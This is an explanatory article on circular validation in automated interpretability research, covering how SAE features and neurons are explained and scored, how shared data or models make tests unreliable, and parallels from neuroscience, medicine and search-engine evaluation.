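# Circular validation in interpretability: testing explanations with data gathered by other models

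## How interpretability findings are explained and tested

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and nobody decides in advance what each number represents. Researchers therefore pick a unit inside the model, describe in words what it responds to, and test the description on examples. Much of this work is now automated, with one language model writing the description and a second one checking it. The check is useful only if it could show that the description is wrong. It may not be able to when the test examples come from the same data or models as the description, or from the description itself. This problem is called circular validation.

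### Units inside a model

The target model is the model whose internals researchers want to explain. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token at every layer. A neuron is one position in the vector inside a layer's feed-forward network. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as active when its value is above zero. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

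Neurons are hard to explain because many are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several kinds of text that have nothing obvious in common. This is usually attributed to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. Each combination amounts to a direction in the space of activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its basic form:

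z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D z + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the target model's activation vector, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, z is a much longer vector, and x̂ is an approximation of x rebuilt from z. The first term of the loss increases with the error in x̂, the second increases with the number and size of the nonzero entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is a feature. An SAE may have 131,000 features, with only a few dozen active on a given token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found features that are active only on apostrophes, on full stops or on the word "the". The loss doesn't measure whether a feature makes sense to a person, so any label given to a feature is a hypothesis.

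Linear probes start from the other end. A researcher first chooses a label, such as "deceptive", gathers examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier on the activations. In the version that *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses as its baseline, the probability of deception is

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

where h is the activation vector, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w are again a direction, so a linear probe is a unit that comes with its label already attached. The label can still be wrong. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe linear probes for deception that pick up spurious correlations and raise false alarms on responses with no deception in them.

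### The explain-and-score loop

The standard method for explaining units in bulk dates from May 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and then score the explanations. Most scored poorly, and OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. A few months later, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reported that even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates and little causal effect. Researchers adopted the method anyway. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it for SAE features, made it far cheaper, released the code and added five new ways of scoring.

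A feature that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't" illustrates the loop. The research group EleutherAI used this example in 2024. One of the OpenAI researchers had already found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 and noticed that its explanations were too broad. Researchers start out knowing only the feature's index number.

To explain a feature, researchers first run a corpus, called the probe data, through the target model and record how strongly the feature fires on each token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of general text. They selected 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature was active, highlighted the active tokens and listed their strengths. An explainer, in their case the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, used these passages to write a short description of the feature. A scorer then received the description and further passages, without the activations,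 and predicted where the feature fires. The score measures how well the predictions match the recorded activations. Explaining a million features this way would cost about $200, not including scoring.

The choice of which 40 passages to show the explainer can greatly affect how accurate its explanation is. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activations led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of strengths led to an explanation that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, which raised accuracy in one of the tests described below from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages worked better. They led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89, while the wider sample led to a muddled one about prepositions that did hardly better than guessing.

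### Three scores

Four invented passages are enough to show how the scores behave:

- "please don't stop now"
- "the rain won't stop"
- "at the bus stop"
- "two cups of flour"

Count each word as one token, and let the feature fire with equal strength on "stop" in the first two passages and nowhere else.

Simulation is the original score of Bills and colleagues. The scorer, which in this role researchers also call a simulator, predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predicted ones p, over all tokens of all passages together:

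r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

with ā and p̄ as the two averages. A perfect match gives 1 and an unrelated guess gives about 0. Only the pattern counts: as Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, points out, multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves r unchanged. Units fire so rarely that a random sample of text might contain no activation at all. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored on a mixture of the strongest passages and random ones, and this "top-and-random" mixture became the custom, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, and Paulo and colleagues.

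Detection asks for less. The scorer reads whole passages and answers, for each one, whether the unit fires anywhere in it. Researchers grade the answers by balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of activating items with the answer "yes" + share of non-activating items with the answer "no")

Plain accuracy would mislead whenever a test has more of one kind of passage than the other. EleutherAI's early tests had 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones per feature, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would have been right 71 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5, the same as random guessing.

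Fuzzing again tests explanations on single tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and answers whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In "the rain won't stop", the right answer is yes if "stop" is marked and no if "rain" is marked. The score is again balanced accuracy. Pipelines make the wrong items differently. EleutherAI originally put false marks on activating passages, whereas the stored test runs that Chen examined have marks on passages where the feature never fires. Some studies instead use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random activating item ranks above a random non-activating one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses AUC for both detection and fuzzing.

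Suppose a scorer applies each explanation faithfully to the four passages. For fuzzing, it receives the first two passages twice, once with "stop" marked and once with a wrong word marked.

| Explanation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the word "stop" (too broad) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

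The broad explanation scores 1.00 on fuzzing because "stop" is the right word in every passage where the feature fires, and this version of fuzzing never shows the word in any other passage. Its other two scores are lower only because of the bus stop passage. With a second recipe in place of that passage, the broad explanation scores 1.00 on all three tests.

A hard negative is a passage that resembles the activating examples but does not activate the unit, such as "at the bus stop". Random text contains few hard negatives, because most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data and a random non-activating passage could be about anything. Paulo and colleagues warn that these random passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain context. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rank the evidence for a feature description in *Sparse Autoencoders for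 Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They consider selected activating examples weak evidence, and correct predictions on unseen activating and non-activating examples moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they require hard negatives and counterexamples, along with proof that the description distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

Real features show the same split between scores. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B, which the explainer described as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right verb when it was marked but could not tell which passages would activate the feature. Another feature, described as web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because a simulator also has to work out which part of the address activates the feature. Across 800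 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.44 between detection and simulation. They recommend using more than one score.

Scores depend on the explanation's content: in the tests of Paulo and colleagues, the median detection score was 0.74 for real explanations and 0.51 for random ones. Averages over many features are also stable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the automated interpretability test of SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs, five times on one SAE with different random seeds and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But individual features' scores can change considerably even when the average is stable. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a fresh sample of activating examples from the same corpus, the ten features with the best simulation or detection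 scores overlapped with the earlier ten about as much as chance would predict, or less. This matters to anyone who selects a single feature for its high score and then relies on it.

### Where other models enter

In the loop described so far, the passages come from a corpus, and the target model's recorded activations determine which passages count as activating. Other models can do parts of this work at four points.

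The first is finding examples. Text on a rare subject may hardly appear in a random sample, so researchers can use a retriever, a search system that ranks documents or images by their match to a query. (Paulo and colleagues also turn search into a score, by ranking passages on their similarity to the explanation.)

Models can also write the examples. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, in which a helper model summarises the phrases that most activate a unit, then writes new text to fit its summary. The summary's score is the unit's average response to that text minus its average response to unrelated text. For vision models, an image generator can make the test images.

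Bills and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write explanations, but other groups fine-tune a model to write them. If the training rewards explanations that agree with another model's predictions of when a unit fires, it can pass mistakes in those predictions on to the explainer.

Scoring is the fourth place where a language model can be involved, and it almost always is. In SAEBench, the same model writes the description and then uses it to make the predictions. Feldhus and Kopf object that the scorer is opaque, so a high score may reflect its skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description. Chen's results give this concern some support, since simple rules that don't use the explanation can score well on some of these tests.

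None of this makes a test invalid by itself, because a search engine can still find a passage that refutes an explanation, and a language model can still write one. The test becomes unreliable when the model's role in it makes such a passage unlikely to appear.

### A plain case of circular validation

If all 40 passages in the explainer's sample for the "stop" feature happen to contain "don't stop", the explainer writes "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow. In a test that EleutherAI calls generation scoring, researchers give this description to a language model, ask it for ten passages that should activate the feature, and run them through the target model. The language model writes ten sentences containing "don't stop", the feature fires on all ten, and the explanation gets a perfect score.

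The description is still false, because the feature also fires after "won't". The test missed this error because the description determined what the examples contained, and it left out "won't". Every activation in the test was a real measurement, and measuring more accurately would not have revealed the error.

Validation is circular when an explanation would probably pass the test even if it were false, because the explanation and the test depend on the same data, model or assumption. In this case, both depend on the assumption that "don't" is the only word that matters.

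The same ten-passage test would have caught a different mistake. If the explainer had written "words about road traffic", the language model would have produced sentences about lorries and junctions, and the feature would have fired on few of them or none. When EleutherAI tried generation scoring, it found that a significant fraction of explanations failed to produce activating sentences. A test can be circular for one error and still detect another, so calling a method circular makes little sense without naming the error it would miss.

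The shared source can also be a published paper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines AI systems that explain the roles of components inside a model. Researchers grade these systems by comparing their explanations with those of human experts. The system in the study appeared competitive with the experts, but the experts' findings were already published, and a language model may have learned them in training and be repeating them. If so, the match is no evidence that the system worked anything out from the components themselves.

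## Why a shared source weakens a test

The too-narrow explanation of the "stop" feature passed generation scoring with ten activating sentences out of ten. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a pass like that is worth:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × P(pass | true) / P(pass | false)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the chance that a true explanation passes the test divided by the chance that a false one does. If false explanations pass as often as true ones, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds. A shared source weakens the test by making false explanations more likely to pass. For example, an explanation that wrongly leaves out "won't" is almost certain to pass generation scoring.

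### What a second pass adds

Suppose half the explanations in a batch are true, and a test passes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which raises the probability that an explanation is true from 0.5 to 0.82.

A second test has the same pass rates. With probability c it repeats the first test's result, and otherwise its result is independent. An explanation that passes the first test then passes the second with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.9 if it is true and c + (1 − c) × 0.2 if it is false.

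| Second test copies the first | Both pass, if true | Both pass, if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.81 | 0.04 | 20.25 | 0.95 |
| half the time | 0.855 | 0.12 | 7.1 | 0.88 |
| always | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.82 |

Copying half the time hardly changes how often true explanations pass both tests, but it triples the rate for false ones. Even copying one time in ten lowers the ratio of the true rate to the false rate from 20.25 to 14.6. A researcher who assumes the tests are independent will report 0.95 in every row.

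Running more tests doesn't help if they all miss the same error. If 10% of false explanations contain an error that examples from a certain source can never expose, those explanations pass every test built from that source. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed 1 / 0.1 = 10, however many tests are run, so a prior probability of 0.5 can't rise above 0.91.

These pass rates are invented. To measure them for a real interpretability pipeline, researchers would need many explanations they already know to be true or false. Other fields have faced the same problem and measured its effects.

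### Reused data

An explanation and its test can depend on each other through reused data, shared model knowledge or a shared upstream corpus. Reused data means using the same examples or measurements both to form a claim and to check it, which neuroscientists call double dipping.

A brain scan records activity in about 100,000 small cubes, called voxels, and researchers usually select the voxels that respond to their experiment before analysing them further. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) shows what can happen when both steps use the same scans. Subjects looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels that differed between conditions. They then split the scans, training a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing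 it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the category of the object and the subject's task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The same procedure was just as accurate on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels using separate data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for the object category fell to about 75%, which was still significant. The first analysis could not distinguish the object-category finding, which was real but exaggerated, from the task finding, which was noise.

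The split into odd and even runs came too late to separate training data from test data, because all the runs had already been used for selection. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by searching 131,000 SAE features for the one that best separates honest from deceptive transcripts, and only then setting aside half of the transcripts for testing.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also read all 134 functional brain scan papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion may often have been small or irrelevant to the main point.

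Reused measurements can also make results look worse than they are. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure, taking photographs from the same website and paying online workers to check the labels. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%. The new photographs were supposed to be no harder, because the team had matched them to the old ones on selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a photograph shows what its label says.

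Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to this matching. They compare it to sorting coins, some rigged to land heads every time and others fair. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that land heads all ten times, those coins will look identical to the rigged ones until they are flipped again. The original team had estimated selection frequency from about ten workers per photograph, so some of the new photographs got in by luck. In those first measurements, selection frequency averaged 73% for the new set and 71% for the old. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers, the order reversed, with 80.7% for the new set and 85.2% for the old. (Both figures rose, probably because the team screened its workers.) Correcting for the bias reduced the average accuracy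 drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

The same kind of luck would explain why the top ten features in van der Ben and colleagues' fresh sample overlapped with their original top ten no more than chance would predict.

In medicine, incorporation bias occurs when researchers judge a test against a diagnosis that the test helped to make. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (2013) gives the example of a study on whether a hand X-ray can predict which finger fractures will need surgery. Surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the X-ray is partly predicting a decision that it influenced. The paper found the same bias in all three police studies it examined, because each judged a field sobriety test against evidence of impairment that included the test's own results.

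### Shared knowledge and shared corpora

Two tests can be dependent without having any data in common, if they tend to fail on the same cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2015) includes a constructed example. A new test detects 80% of infections. Researchers compare it with a reference test that detects only 50% but never raises a false alarm. If the two tests miss infections independently, the comparison gives the right answer, 80%. If their results among infected people have a correlation of 0.4, the chance that both detect an infection is

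0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.48

and the new test appears to detect 0.48 / 0.5 = 96% of infections. Among the infections that the reference test misses, it detects only 64%, but those patients count as healthy in the study.

Language models that have learned the same associations can agree because of those associations. An explainer may produce the obvious reading of a set of passages, and a scorer with similar training may then favor the same reading.

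Research on search engines has directly measured how a shared source weakens a test. People used to judge whether a search result answered a query, and language models now do much of this work. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) compared human judgments of the 60 best systems from a 2024 search competition with those of a language-model judge called Umbrela. The two mostly agreed on which systems were better, differing on about 8% of pairs. This corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.84, where tau is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. When the team re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's own grades, disagreement rose to 18% of pairs, with a tau of 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.44. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's grades but between 0.68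 and 0.72 by human grades.

Umbrela was the judge in both rounds. It agreed well with people in the first round, but most of the systems in that round did not use such a judge themselves. Similarly, when researchers check a scorer against human ratings, the check covers the kind of explanations they had at the time. It may not cover explanations that a later system has tuned to get high scores from that scorer.

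Switching to a judge from another company is only a partial remedy. Dietz and colleagues point out that models from different families have overlapping training data, so a bias may survive the switch.

Probe data can have the same problem. Suppose the explainer's passages and the test passages are separate random samples from a collection of formal reports in which nobody writes "won't". The fresh sample protects against coincidences, but the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" will pass on every sample from that collection, however large. An error caused by something missing from the corpus will only show up in text from elsewhere.

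Human reviewers don't always make a test more independent either. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first were more likely to accept it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) describes a related problem in which someone who knows that a first test was positive may search the second scan harder for signs of disease. Even an answer key that people wrote in private offers little protection if a language model can guess its contents.

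Sometimes the shared knowledge is what a field already knows. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than 3,000 studies over a decade suffered from circular reasoning that presents existing knowledge as a new discovery. Rubinov recommends building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing proposed discoveries against it. In interpretability, a baseline without the explanation can serve a similar purpose by showing how much of a score comes from patterns unrelated to the explanation.

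### Finding a hypothesis and confirming it

Researchers can still use examples gathered by other models to form explanations. A search engine may find twenty passages that suggest an explanation nobody would have thought of, and the explanation is no less likely to be true because a machine found them. But the same passages can't also test the explanation. The explainer wrote it to fit them, so it would fit them whether or not it was true of the feature in general. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe data that helped form a hypothesis as "used up".

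Another useful check on a result found by searching is to estimate how likely the same search would be to find an effect this strong if the data held only noise. If a large SAE had 131,000 features and none had anything to do with deception, a statistical test with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would still flag about 131 of them. A researcher who reports the best one without mentioning the search has therefore given very little evidence that it is related to deception.

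The Umbrela experiment shows that a model can help find improvements even when it is bad at confirming them. Re-sorting the results by Umbrela's grades made the search systems better according to human judges too, and Dietz and colleagues recommend that developers do this. The grades became misleading only when they were also used to measure the improvement.

Splitting the data between selection and confirmation leaves less for each. Cross-validation reduces this problem by rotating which part is held back, but each round has to repeat the whole search for features without that part.

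### When dependence does no harm

No test is completely independent of the explanation it tests, because the two share at least the target model and the English language. The likelihood ratio is a more workable standard than complete independence, since a shared element matters only to the extent that it changes how often false explanations pass compared with true ones. Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept selection from the same data if researchers can show that the selection would not influence the result when no real effect is present. Choosing a brain region purely by its anatomy meets this condition, and so does choosing SAE features at random.

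Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of dependence and find it negligible. Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical and Clinical Evaluation of a Fully Automated ... PCR Assay*, tested a new method for detecting bacteria in 43 blood samples. They counted a microbe as present if at least two of five methods, including the new one, found it. The new method detected 45 of 47 microbes, or 95.74%. At a reviewer's request, the team repeated the analysis with only the other four methods as the reference, and the figure became 44 of 46, or 95.65%. The overlap barely changed the result because at least two other methods had also found nearly every microbe.

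Tai and colleagues could check this because they had a separate result from each method. Without separate results, the error may be impossible to correct. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* (2026) reviews studies in which the appearance of the tongue may have been part of the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. It concludes that this may have inflated accuracy by an unknown amount and that no statistical adjustment can restore the missing independence.

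Comparisons are often less distorted than absolute scores, because an error that affects both sides equally largely cancels out. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (2015) simulated comparisons of two medical tests against an imperfect reference. The estimated difference in accuracy was strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not. By the same logic, a scorer may compare two explainers fairly if they are equally related to it, but unfairly if only one comes from its own model family.

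ImageNet is an encouraging case. Researchers had tuned their classifiers on the same test photographs for years, which could have explained the newest models' lead, but Recht and colleagues found almost the same ranking on their new photographs. Each point of accuracy gained on the old set corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new one. The correction by Engstrom and colleagues lowers this to 1.01, give or take 0.09. The corrected figure is weaker evidence against overfitting, but it still gives no sign that progress on the old test set was illusory.

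Dependence can even make a test stricter, if the tester uses the explanation to look for places where it might fail. Given the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'", a language model could write sentences with "stop" in every other context it can generate. One of them will probably contain "won't stop", the feature will fire, and the explanation will fail. If a second test of this kind passes 90% of true explanations but only 5% of the false ones that passed the first test, two passes have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 × 18 = 81, four times as high as with two independent tests. This works only if the tester uses the target model's activations to decide what counts as a counterexample, and if the language model produces the right alternative, since without "won't" the stricter test has the same gap as the easy one.

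### Checking a model against itself

Sometimes there is no trustworthy outside standard. Hansen (2026) proposes a test for such cases in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a US Federal Reserve working paper. A language model first labels a text, for instance as negative in tone, and then writes new texts to match the label. The label fails if an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, shows that the original is clearly less similar to the new texts than they are to one another.

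Two further conditions are meant to rule out circularity. When the model labels its own new texts, it must recover the label it started from (in at least 90% of cases in Hansen's experiments). Texts written for different labels must also differ clearly from each other.

The procedure does catch mistakes. When the model wrongly labeled a passage from a bank's annual report as discussing investments, the label failed the test. The label "mostly negative", on a five-step sentiment scale, also failed for two passages, because the model recovered it from its own texts only 5% to 7% of the time. Hansen also tried the method on sentences from financial news that people had already rated. It accepted 68% to 82% of the model's labels, depending on how much the human raters had agreed with one another, while 65% to 92% of the labels matched the human ones. Where the method and the human labels conflict,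 Hansen lets the researcher decide which one defines the truth.

Hansen identifies one error the method can't detect. If a model labels positive texts as negative and negative texts as positive, and makes the same swap when it writes, every check passes. Hansen considers this highly unlikely because the two biases would have to cancel exactly. This view seems too optimistic when one model does both jobs, because, as Hansen notes, a language model labels and writes with the same network and learned representations. A model that had learned to treat "vague" as "short" would label short texts as vague and write short texts when asked for vague ones.

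Passing the test therefore shows that the model uses a label consistently, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the label means what people think it means. Despite its faults, generation scoring has an advantage here because the target model's activations determine whether a sentence supports the explanation.

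## Examples found by search systems

Researchers who want to know whether a feature responds to tax law can search a large collection for texts about tax law and record how often the feature fires on them. These texts are real and usually on the right subject. But the search system returns only a few texts out of thousands, and those few may share another property, such as a formal style, that the feature actually responds to.

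### How a retriever chooses

Most recent retrievers are dense, which means that they compare vectors instead of words. An embedding model turns every document in the collection into a vector d, and an index stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the model turns it into a vector q as well, and the index finds the documents most similar to it, often by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

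The retriever returns the k documents with the highest similarity. A second model, called a reranker, may then read the query alongside each of these documents and reorder them. Older, lexical retrievers such as BM25 need no embeddings. They score a document by the words it shares with the query and give rare words more weight.

An embedding combines a text's topic, length, style and vocabulary in one vector, with no separate entry for topic, so any of them can raise or lower the similarity. Only the k most similar documents enter the test, so a small difference in similarity can decide whether a document is included.

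### Search as selection

Let p(x) be the share of texts of type x in the collection, and s(x) the chance that the retriever returns such a text. Then

p(x | retrieved) ∝ p(x)s(x)

For two types of text on the same subject, this becomes

odds of formal among retrieved texts = odds of formal in the collection × s(formal) / s(informal)

The test is biased if s(x) and the unit's activation both depend on the same property other than the concept in the explanation. A retriever that favors short texts therefore adds little bias to the test of a feature that doesn't respond to length.

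Suppose a feature responds to formal style. It fires on 90% of formal texts and 10% of informal ones, whatever their subject, but its label is "tax law". A researcher retrieves 100 tax texts, of which 80 are formal, and adds 100 random texts as controls, of which 20 are formal. The feature fires on

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of the tax texts

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 of the controls

A scorer that follows the label answers "yes" to every tax text and "no" to every control. It correctly classifies 74 of the 100 texts that activate the feature and 74 of the 100 that don't, so its balanced accuracy is 0.74, the same as the median detection score that Paulo and colleagues found for real explanations.

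If the researcher picks controls that are also 80% formal, the feature fires on 74% of both groups and the score drops to 0.50, no better than guessing. A feature that did respond to tax law, firing on 90% of tax texts and 10% of others, would score 0.90 with either set of controls. Matching the controls on style therefore exposes the false label without lowering the score of a true one, but only a researcher who already suspects that style matters will think to do this.

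The retriever may not account for all of the 0.74. If 60% of the tax texts in the collection are formal, a random sample of them would give the false label a score of 0.66. A retriever that is 2.7 times as likely to return a formal tax text as an informal one would raise the formal share to 80% and add the other 0.08. Someone who gathered tax texts by hand would avoid the retriever's preference for formal texts, but most tax texts in the collection would still be formal.

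### Where interpretability uses search

In embedding scoring, Paulo and colleagues use a retriever to score explanations. The explanation is the query, and the documents are a mix of passages that activate the feature and random passages that don't. An embedding model with 400 million parameters ranks the passages by similarity to the explanation, and the score is the AUC of this ranking. With 100 passages per feature, scoring 100,000 features costs about $50, compared with $588 for detection with Llama 70B.

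The retriever's biases affect the score directly here, even though it doesn't select the passages, because a passage can be similar to the explanation for the wrong reason. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, an explanation about words that connect clauses or indicate movement scored 0.74 on embedding and only 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages mentioned motion, which was enough for a high embedding score, but the simulator picked the wrong words. Another explanation, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding. Its feature fired on "plus" in sentences such as one about potato bread, which doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions.

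When people rated 81 of the explanations, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.32 with embedding scores, 0.59 with detection and 0.69 with fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues recommend embedding scoring for quick iteration and for separating clearly bad explanations from good ones.

Search can also supply hard negatives. According to EleutherAI's documentation for delphi, its software for generating and scoring explanations, an embedding model converts activating and non-activating passages into vectors. FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, indexes the vectors, and delphi picks the non-activating passages most similar to the activating ones. The target model's recorded activations determine which passages are non-activating, so the retriever can leave out useful passages but can't mislabel any.

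With this option on, delphi also switches to an explainer that is given up to five non-activating passages along with the activating ones. This should make explanations more precise, but the same embedding model then picks the contrasts for both the explanation and the test. If it misses an important contrast, both will lack it. For the "stop" feature, a search by meaning might return "please don't leave yet" for "please don't stop now" but miss "at the bus stop", because that passage is about transport. A plain word search for "stop" would find it. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding counterexamples without a text embedding model, by looking for SAE features whose directions are similar to that of the feature under test.

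A third use is to gather examples for linear probes. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, start from a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the links between them. A user who enters "house" first chooses a meaning, such as the building or the television drama. The system then collects sentences from the matching Wikipedia articles, or images from Wikimedia Commons that link to the Wikidata entry for that meaning or one of its subtypes. For "cat" it found 31,158 images, compared with 1,080 in Pascal VOC, a standard labeled collection. The system uses no neural retriever, but it still selects examples, because s(x) depends on whether an image has the right link.

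Tětková and colleagues trained linear probes for the same five concepts on Wikimedia and Pascal VOC images and compared their directions in an image model. The directions had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.85 when only the random negative examples changed, but 0.15 to 0.35 when the source of the images changed. The probes still worked fairly well on the other collection. Those trained on Wikimedia images correctly classified about 65% to 85% of Pascal VOC images in the later layers, compared with 80% to 90% of held-out Wikimedia images. A researcher who tested only on held-out images from the same source wouldn't see that another source gives a very different direction. However, the collections differ in more than how their images were selected, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap is due to search.

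### A preference for model-written text

The best-studied bias in retrievers is source bias, a preference for model-written text over human text with the same meaning. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used Llama 2 to rewrite every document in two standard search collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (109,739 texts from Wikipedia). They then mixed the rewrites with the originals and ran the usual queries. Human raters judged the two versions equally relevant in 99 of 100 sampled pairs.

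The team measured how well each kind of document ranked and reported the relative difference:

Relative Δ = (human − model) / [½ × (human + model)] × 100%

At the top rank, "human" is the share of queries for which the first result was a relevant human-written document, and "model" is the share for which it was a relevant rewrite. On the SciFact queries, a retriever called ANCE put a relevant original first for 15.3% and a relevant rewrite first for 24.7%, a relative difference of −47%. BM25 put relevant originals first more often than relevant rewrites, at 26.7% and 21.0%. After a reranker called monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results, relevant originals came first for 19.7% of queries and relevant rewrites for 39.7%.

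The gap narrows as more results are counted. It was −14% over ANCE's first five results, since five results often have room for both versions. Source bias is therefore a greater risk for a test that takes only the top few results than for one that takes hundreds.

### Where the preference comes from

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, attribute source bias to perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Conventional, fluent text has low perplexity, and so does most model-written text. The team had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several sampling temperatures, which changes how predictable the wording is while keeping the meaning nearly the same. Across temperatures, lower average perplexity went with higher average relevance scores from the retriever ANCE, with correlations below −0.8 on all three datasets.

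Wang and colleagues then estimated the causal effect of perplexity on relevance scores with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from its source, human or model, and the second predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and they call it relatively weak. The method also relies on the strong assumption that no other difference between the sources affects the scores. Predicted perplexity takes only two values, one for each source, so the regression would attribute the whole gap in scores to perplexity even if something else caused it.

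Two papers from 2026 trace the bias to training instead. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, point out that the retrievers in the first study had all been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages marked as relevant. They tested retrievers on the same mixed collections before and after this training. The retrievers were unsupervised beforehand, meaning they had learned from text without relevance labels.

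| Retriever | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (lexical) | +23.9 | +16.5 |
| Contriever, unsupervised | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| Contriever, after MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| E5, unsupervised | −117.2 | +51.0 |
| E5, after MS MARCO | −37.7 | −17.2 |

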